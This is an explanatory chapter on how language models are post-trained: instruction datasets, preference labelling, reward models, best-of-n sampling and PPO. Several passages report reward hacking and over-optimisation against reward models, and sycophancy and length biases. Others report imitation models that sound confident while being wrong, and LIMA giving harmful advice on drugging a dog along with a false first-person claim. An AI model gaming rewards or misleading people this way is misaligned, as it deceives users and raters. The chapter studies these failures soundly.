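Researchers had spent years building datasets for tasks such as translation and judging the sentiment of film reviews. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their datasets. A template could turn a film review and its label into a question about the reviewer's opinion and the answer to it. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking for a review that expresses a given opinion. They used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset so that the large ones would not dominate.

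Public datasets overlap heavily, which makes it hard to test whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, contains 25 datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. If a model trains on 24 of them, the last one isn't a new task. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted their datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that whole cluster out of the training data.

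On tasks from these unseen clusters, FLAN did better than GPT-3 did without examples on 20 of 25 datasets, and better than GPT-3 did with examples on 10. This comparison used the template that worked best for FLAN on development data. Performance on unseen tasks rose as the researchers added training clusters and had not levelled off at seven, the most they tried. When they trained on the same inputs and outputs without written instructions, performance was much worse, so practice with many tasks does not explain the whole gain.

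Only large models benefited. Models with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse on unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the 40 or so training tasks took up all their capacity. Later base models of similar size do benefit from fine-tuning, including the Mistral model that Zhao and colleagues trained on SkillMix, so this threshold probably reflects the models and data of 2021. Size still seemed to matter a year later, when Google's Flan-T5 models, trained on about 1,800 tasks, improved more the larger they were, according to Mu.

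### Why public tasks disappointed on real requests

Ouyang and colleagues compared these datasets with their own by training the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on each. They used about a million examples each from FLAN and T0++. For each dataset, they kept the checkpoint with the best reward-model score, which came after 896,000 examples. Contractors then rated the models' answers to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI.

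Both models did better than plain GPT-3. But after nearly a million training examples, they did only about as well as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, which two researchers had found by experimenting for an hour each. The model that OpenAI trained on about 13,000 of its own demonstrations did clearly better. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers to that model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time.

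Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to build public datasets as varied as the requests people send.

The test favoured OpenAI's data. The requests came from customers of OpenAI's earlier instruction-following models, the contractors belonged to the same pool as those who wrote the demonstrations, and the reward model that selected the checkpoints had learned from the same group's preferences. But this is the test that should matter to a developer who wants to serve those customers. It shows that 13,000 well-suited examples can be more useful than a million poorly suited ones, even though the larger dataset improved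 scores on academic tasks.

### Having a model write the examples

Contractors are slow and expensive, so developers began using language models to write examples. In Self-Instruct, one such method, developers give a model a few seed examples, ask for similar but new ones, add these to the pool, and repeat.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the method to build a set of factual questions and answers. They started with ten pairs, showed ChatGPT five at random, and asked for more like them until they had 6,000. For a broader dataset, they gathered conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT, a website where users shared their chats with ChatGPT.

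Models can also write specific kinds of examples that a training dataset lacks. Jurafsky and Martin describe a project in which a model rephrased harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money, and wrote refusals, which the researchers then checked by hand. Adding just 500 of these examples to a large instruction dataset substantially reduced the trained model's harmful output.

### LIMA's thousand examples

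In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues tested how well a model could learn from a small set of carefully chosen examples. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote another 200 examples themselves.

From Stack Exchange, the researchers kept only highly rated answers of moderate length that did not use the first person or mention other answers. They wanted varied requests with answers in a uniform style. They then trained LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on the 1,000 examples, which totaled about 750,000 tokens.

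Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 requests. They judged LIMA's answer better or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also usually beat the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer a "how to" question. Removing the quality filters lowered the score by about half a point. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference.

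This last result shows that more examples of one kind stopped helping on requests for advice, explanations and stories, but not that 1,000 examples are enough for mathematics or programming. The test also resembled the training data. Two groups of researchers wrote the training and test requests, but they acknowledge significant contact between the groups, and 43 of the 50 test requests they analysed had a training example in a similar format. LIMA still did about as well on 20 requests without such an example, though that is a small sample.

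Developers have since returned to large datasets, now mostly written by models. The RLHF Book reports that about 10,000 human-written examples were enough for the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, but that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. It suggests about a million prompts as a basis for the later stages, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. It says small, focused sets can still do well in narrow areas such as chat, which fits LIMA's results. The section on what each stage changed describes a current mixture that Olmo 3's developers published in full.

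The book also advises choosing prompts that resemble the intended use, advice that the FLAN comparison supports. It adds that later training can repair some noise in the demonstrations, so developers no longer need this stage to produce a finished assistant.

### Imitating the style without the ability

Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on their collection of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, and training on more conversations didn't help.

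One of their examples shows how the raters could have been misled. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, both ChatGPT and the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was wrong throughout. To a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject, the two answers look equally confident and well organised. The researchers had removed programming requests from the human test because the crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

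The gap is largest on tasks that the training data barely cover. The model trained on the 6,000 synthetic factual questions improved greatly on real questions of that type and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Larger base models also gave better results. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should invest in better base models instead of imitating someone else's assistant.

The later success of synthetic data is consistent with the paper's findings, because today's developers start from much stronger base models and generate examples for the particular skills they want. The paper's warning about evaluation still applies, since a developer who asks people only which answer they like can mistake a change of style for a gain in ability. The section on what each stage changed further discusses how much of fine-tuning's effect is style.

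### Training on facts the model does not know

A contractor who writes an answer may include a fact that the base model never learned. Training then rewards the model for stating something it has no basis for, and researchers had long suspected that this teaches models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions and a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family.

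The researchers first tested what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

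The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the unknown ones, accuracy fell. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has fitted, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has fitted. If half the dataset is known and half unknown, a model that has fitted only the known half should score about 40.6%. Its expected score drops to 36.4% once it has fitted everything.

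The damage extended to facts the model had known well. In the table, "reliably known" facts are those the model always got right with greedy decoding before training, and "long training" means 50 epochs:

| Training data | All questions, best point | All questions, long training | Reliably known facts, best point | Reliably known facts, long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
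| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Training only on unknown facts is an extreme case, and the natural mixture did far less harm. Developers can reduce the risk by stopping training early or filtering out the unknown facts. But filtering can go too far, because the model apparently also needs to train on facts it gets right only some of the time. A model trained only on facts it reliably got right scored 40.5%, while one trained on facts it had got right with some prompts but not others scored 43.6%.

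Early stopping conflicts with the habit of training for many epochs to get answers people like. Gekhman and colleagues used one-line answers, so their epoch counts don't carry over directly to a dataset like InstructGPT's. But a developer who picks checkpoints by ratings alone could miss a decline in accuracy.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that when a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those responses are confident, the model will answer confidently. This suggests that examples in which the assistant admits it doesn't know could teach the model to do the same. The paper also cites a study which found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

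Fine-tuning is also a poor way to add knowledge on purpose. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), training a model on facts about new individuals quickly damaged its knowledge of individuals from pretraining, and it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data only partly prevented the loss.

### Gaps in the data

A model can also fail because its training data lacked a certain kind of request. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations with follow-up questions, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following instructions within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and retrained the model, the share of excellent answers rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 answers to 1 in 46.

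LIMA was also weak on safety, since only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. One user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by putting something in its food, and LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. The answer also included a first-person claim to have used the drug on dogs, even though the researchers had filtered first-person answers out of the Stack Exchange data.

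These gaps are fairly easy to close once a developer has found them. Finding them is harder, because test requests similar to the training data can leave out the same kinds of requests, and the average score then doesn't measure how the model handles them.

### What demonstrations cannot express

A broad and accurate set of demonstrations is hard to produce, because someone has to be able to do each task and take the time to do it well. Zhou and colleagues name the effort of writing examples as the main drawback of their approach. A model can write the examples instead, but its mistakes enter the data unless someone checks for them.

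Many requests also have no single right answer. Mu gives the example of a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. Suppose the story has ten equally good openings and the demonstration uses one. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.30. A model that gives 0.5 to the demonstrated opening and 0.5 to nonsense gets a penalty of only 0.69, even though half its stories would start with nonsense.

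The loss also takes no account of how serious a mistake is. Mu's example is the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Calling it an adventure show would be a small error, and calling it a musical would be a large one. Here are two invented models that have reached that word:

| Model | "fantasy" | "adventure" | "musical" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

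The penalty depends only on the probability of "fantasy", so both models receive the same penalty, although model B calls the show a musical four times as often. Anyone who compared a few of their answers would prefer model A, but a dataset of demonstrations cannot record that preference.

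## Collecting comparisons and training a reward model

Comparing two answers lets a labeller record that one is worse than the other, which a demonstration can't show. For example, a labeller can record that calling Avatar a musical is worse than calling it an adventure show. The preferred answer doesn't have to be correct, so labellers can give useful feedback even when every answer is flawed.

Comparing two answers is also easier than writing one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked two models who the South African president was. One answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer. Making that choice takes seconds and no writing skill, but the label doesn't record the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the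 cautious advice or the greater length.

Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known as the RLHF Book, that developers usually train on relative judgments and keep marks, such as scores out of five, as extra information. Marks can be hard to compare because two labellers may score the same response differently even when they agree on its quality. For relative judgments, labellers often choose from a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and most developers then reduce the answer to a choice between A and B.

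### From choices to scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward r. To learn it from choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden positive strength s and assumes that a labeller picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

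Writing each strength as s = e^r lets the reward be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice:

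L = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Reward of chosen answer minus reward of rejected one | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pushes the two rewards apart. When the rewards differ by 1 in the wrong order, the push is almost three times as strong as when they differ by 1 in the right order. Llama 2's developers also subtracted a margin from the gap when labellers had a strong preference, so that the model had to separate those answers further. According to Lambert, they dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much.

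The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged, so a reward of 2 can't be interpreted on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, A's must be 2 higher than C's, so the formula predicts that labellers will pick A over C 88% of the time. No set of rewards can fit a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

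### How OpenAI trained its reward model

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so one ranking yields many comparisons for little extra reading. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

The researchers took a fine-tuned model with 6 billion weights and replaced its output layer, which scores possible next tokens, with one that outputs a single reward. They chose this size to save computation and because training a reward model with 175 billion weights could be unstable.

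Suppose a contractor ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the model gives them rewards of 2, 1, 1.5 and 0. Only B and C are in the wrong order. That pair has a loss of 0.97, and the other five have losses between 0.13 and 0.47. The loss for the prompt is the average over all six pairs, which is 0.40.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, but the model overfitted within a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so it could appear in up to eight separate updates and the model could start to memorise it. The researchers therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and used them in a single update. This improved accuracy on new comparisons and saved computation, since the model processed each answer once instead of eight times. Averaging over each prompt's pairs also keeps a prompt with nine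 answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

### Who compares, and by what rules

OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and said which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

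The researchers also wrote the instructions. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from a different order of priorities than the one OpenAI used to judge the finished assistant.

A single instruction to contractors can affect how the model later behaves. InstructGPT hedged when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect it did so because they had asked contractors to reward epistemic humility. Contractors may have picked hedged answers too often, and the reward model then learned to score hedging highly.

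Developers also have to choose which models write the answers. Most of InstructGPT's answers came from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert advises comparing answers from the model being trained or from closely related models, because models write differently and the reward model should be trained on the kind of answers it will score. Older comparisons therefore become less useful as the model improves. Llama 2's developers collected preferences in 14 rounds. Lambert describes a small data contract, of about $500,000, in which data arrives weekly for six weeks and much of the early data is likely to be discarded.

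### When labellers disagree

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons on average. A separate group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other on 77.3%.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the reward model on new people by dividing their contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of the excluded group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to this pool of contractors, but it is weaker evidence about people outside the pool.

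Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and how far a reward model could improve on 72.4% depends on how labellers' disagreements are spread across pairs. Suppose that on every pair, each labeller picks the generally preferred answer with probability 0.836. Two labellers then agree 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 72.6% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match a given labeller 83.6% of the time. But if labellers always agree on 45.2% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they also agree 0.452 + 0.548/2 = 72.6% of the time, and no reward model could match a given labeller more often than that. These cases are hard to distinguish with OpenAI's data because, to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each.

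The reward also hides disagreement between labellers. If 60% of them choose a short answer over a long one, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' rewards is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The difference is the same whether every labeller chooses the short answer 60% of the time or 60% of labellers always choose it and the rest never do. An assistant trained to maximise this reward would give everyone short answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose judgments should perhaps count for more. They suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups.

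### Labels from a check or another model

Some comparisons need no human judgment. For a mathematics problem, software can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For precise instructions, Lambert describes asking a model twice for a poem about a goldfish, once with the rule that every sentence must start with "g" and once without it. The comparison uses the prompt that includes the rule, with the poem written under the rule as the chosen answer and the other poem as the rejected one.

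Reward models can also score reasoning. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the correct answer. A process reward model learns from labels that mark each step, usually as correct, neutral or incorrect, so it could catch faulty reasoning even when the answer is correct, as in LaMDA's penguin problem.

For open-ended requests, developers can have a language model make the comparison. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, named after its written list of principles, the constitution. In the first part, the model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle and revises it, often several times with different principles. The developers then fine-tune the model on the final revisions. In the second part, a model reads a request, two answers labelled A and B, and one or more principles, and picks the better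 answer. The developers then train a reward model on these choices in the usual way.

Early versions compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", while current ones usually have the judge explain its reasoning first. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic's reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human ones.

The main attraction of AI comparisons is their price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and an AI comparison less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model.

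How well the labels match depends on the task and on how developers ask. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) measured how often Llama-3.1-405B agreed with existing human preferences, in percent:

| Task | Judge compares both answers | Judge scores each answer separately |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Helpfulness | 68.1 | 74.3 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 81.6 |

When the model scored each answer separately, it agreed with people at least as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other, although the tasks differ. Scoring worked better than comparing, even though developers ask people to compare because people find it easier. This may be partly because the model favours whichever answer comes first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get 50%. *Unifying Stable Optimization and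 Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also found higher agreement from scoring than from comparing on these three tasks.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's and people's probabilities of preferring one answer to another. If people choose an answer 60% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 80% of the time, a reward model fitted to the AI's labels will put the gap between the two answers' scores at 1.39 instead of 0.41. Collecting more AI labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. One known bias is that models tend to favour their own answers.

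Developers therefore often mix human and AI labels. Lambert cites studies in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. He recommends starting with AI labels, but notes that leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

A newer method gives the judge a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and include softer criteria such as engaging language. This makes the judgment easier to inspect than a preference alone, although a model usually writes the rubric too.

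### Length and style

A reward model can learn to favour any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answers, whether or not it makes them better. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to add about 0.41 for the extra length, which is enough to put a long answer ahead of a slightly better short one. OpenAI told its contractors that helpful answers are not overly long or rambling, but instructions don't always remove such biases. Lambert lists others, including a preference for certain formatting, too much weight on how an answer begins, and sycophancy. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct.

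The size of the reward model can matter too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes by training an assistant against each. With the 7-billion-weight reward model, the reward rose partly because the assistant wrote longer answers. With the 72-billion-weight one, answer length stayed much more stable, and the assistant scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition.

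### Testing before use

The simplest test of a reward model is to hold back some comparisons and count how often it gives the chosen answer the higher reward. OpenAI put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so that the model couldn't benefit from having seen similar requests from the same customer. But held-out labels from the same contractors contain the same biases, so a model that has learned to favour longer answers will still score well if the contractors favoured them too.

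Public benchmarks are a more independent check, though they can have their own biases. The most widely used one, RewardBench, is nearly saturated. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, often only the better answer puts the result in a box, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. The reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A separate set of questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, has several equally good answers. For these, every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the differences among correct answers should be smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers. If "red" scored much higher than the other colours,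 later training might teach the assistant to always give that answer.

Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best, a specialised reward model with 8 billion weights, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5% but did much better on mathematics, scoring 89.8% to the reward model's 77.6%. Both models' results are from mid-2025.

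Other benchmarks focus on particular weaknesses. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that tests whether a reward model can still identify the better answer when length, formatting and style interfere. JudgeBench tests factual and logical correctness instead of taste, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that even GPT-4o and top reward models scored only about 64% on it.

### Best-of-n sampling

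A developer can also use a reward model without training the assistant. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest reward. Unlike the majority vote over chains of thought, this method also works for essays and advice.

Suppose half of an assistant's answers are good, and the reward model picks the good answer from a pair of one good and one bad 72% of the time. If we sample two answers and return the one the reward model scores higher, both are good a quarter of the time and only one is good half the time, so the returned answer is good 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 61% of the time. A perfect reward model would raise this to 75%.

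The weights stay the same, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the assistant's ordinary ones. The usual formula for this shift, as a KL divergence in nats, is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 for two samples, 1.84 for 16 and about 5 for 405. The shift grows only with the logarithm of n, while the text the assistant has to write grows in proportion to n, so large shifts require a very large amount of text.

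Best-of-n sampling also lets researchers try out a reward model with less compute than reinforcement learning needs, and they use it to check whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in practice. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores also selected better programs and mathematical solutions. Malik and colleagues likewise found a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results.

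Benchmark scores for reward models are weaker predictors of results after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on one set of human preferences was between 73% and 76% and correlated only weakly with results after training (r = 0.37). A stricter score that also assessed the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Predictions are especially poor where preferences are personal. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models' rankings on the new benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with only 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks.

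One reason is that a reward model's usefulness depends on the assistant it judges. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop significantly when the reward model and the assistant came from different model families, so a developer can't simply take the top model from a leaderboard.

Selecting for a high reward also selects for the reward model's mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) had three reward models choose among up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgment. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own choices the highest rewards, but the separate model scored those choices lowest. This form of over-optimisation appeared without any change to the assistant's weights.

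## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Best-of-n sampling improves answers only while it is in use, and the assistant has to write n answers for each one a user reads. Reinforcement learning moves the selection into training, so the finished assistant has to write only one answer.

### The loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. A frozen copy of it from before the loop starts, usually the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, serves as the reference. Each turn of the loop goes like this:

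1. The software draws a prompt from a collection. Nobody needs to have answered the prompt or compared answers to it.
2. The policy samples an answer.
3. The reward model reads the prompt and the finished answer and gives a score.
4. The software works out how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference, and subtracts a penalty for the difference.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, and the changed policy writes the next answers.

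Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.36 under the policy and 0.12 under the reference, so it has become three times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.10. If the reward model scores the answer at 1.5 and the penalty is 0.5 per nat, the policy receives 1.5 − 0.55 = 0.95. An answer that has become less likely receives a small bonus, but the average penalty over the policy's own answers is 0.5 times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

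InstructGPT's reinforcement learning loop came from an earlier OpenAI project, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise text in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues kept its training algorithm and KL penalty. Their roughly 31,000 prompts all came from customers.

### InstructGPT's objective

The quantity that InstructGPT's training tried to maximise was

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β ln( π_φ(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ ln π_φ(z) ]

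Here φ is the policy's weights, the only weights that training changes. The first E is an average over prompts x and the answers y that the policy samples for them. The reward model, with its fixed weights θ, gives the score r_θ(x, y). The probability of the answer is π_φ(y|x) under the policy and π_SFT(y|x) under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference, and OpenAI used 0.02.

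The last term, which doesn't depend on rewards, averages ln π_φ(z) over stretches of pretraining text z. This logarithm is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed, so maximising it keeps the policy good at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI set the term's coefficient γ to 27.8 in some models and to zero in others.

A β of 0.02 penalises drift only lightly. In the first section, a shift of 0.37 nats at each of 100 tokens added up to 37 nats. The penalty for that shift is 37 × 0.02 = 0.74, so the shift improves the policy's objective if it raises the reward by more than 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.74 corresponds to labellers picking the better of two answers 68% of the time.

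### Proximal policy optimization

The simplest way to train the policy is to make each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward, as in the policy gradient behind STaR. But rewards vary a lot from one sample to the next, and one oversized update can damage the model that has to write the next batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used, deals with both problems:

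1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the software stores the probability of every token.
2. A second model, the value function, estimates at each token what the answer will earn in the end.
3. The software compares what the answer earned with that estimate. The difference is the advantage, which is positive if the answer turned out better than expected.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.
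5. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, the objective stops rewarding further movement in the same direction.
6. The software discards the batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

The fifth step is the clipping that PPO is known for. With ρ as the token's new probability divided by its old one, and A as its advantage, the algorithm maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

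where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the policy gains nothing from pushing it above 0.12 in that round.

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in each batch, but these changes can accumulate. A token whose probability rises 20% in each of ten successive batches goes from 0.10 to 0.62. The KL penalty discourages large total changes because it always compares the model being trained with the same frozen model.

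InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 sampled answers in 500 batches of 512, using each batch only once. The loop keeps four models running: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function. OpenAI used a reward model and a value function of 6 billion weights each, even for the largest policy. The computation needed to run four models, along with the need to keep sampling fresh answers, is one reason developers have looked for alternatives to PPO.

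### The best possible policy

For a fixed reward and β, it is possible to write down exactly which policy maximises the reward minus the penalty. For one prompt, and leaving out the pretraining term, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Define a candidate by multiplying each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

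Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Putting this into J, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum.

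Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. For β = 1, the products are 0.6, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739, and their sum Z is 2.154.

| | Answer 1 (reward 0) | Answer 2 (reward 1) | Answer 3 (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
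| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the second answer is still the most likely, because the reference model gives it three times the probability of the third. Halving β makes the reward outweigh this difference. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so this training can only redistribute probability among answers the model could already produce.

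With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The optimal policy would give the top-scoring answer practically every time. InstructGPT presumably never came close to that point, since it took 500 batches of small steps, but the formula shows the direction in which training moves the policy. The next section covers the resulting loss of variety.

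### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare four versions of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The plain base model did worst. GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt did considerably better, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations did better still, and InstructGPT, the version trained with reinforcement learning, did best. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 ± 4%, and to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73%.

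These customers even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for them post-training helped more than making the model a hundred times larger.

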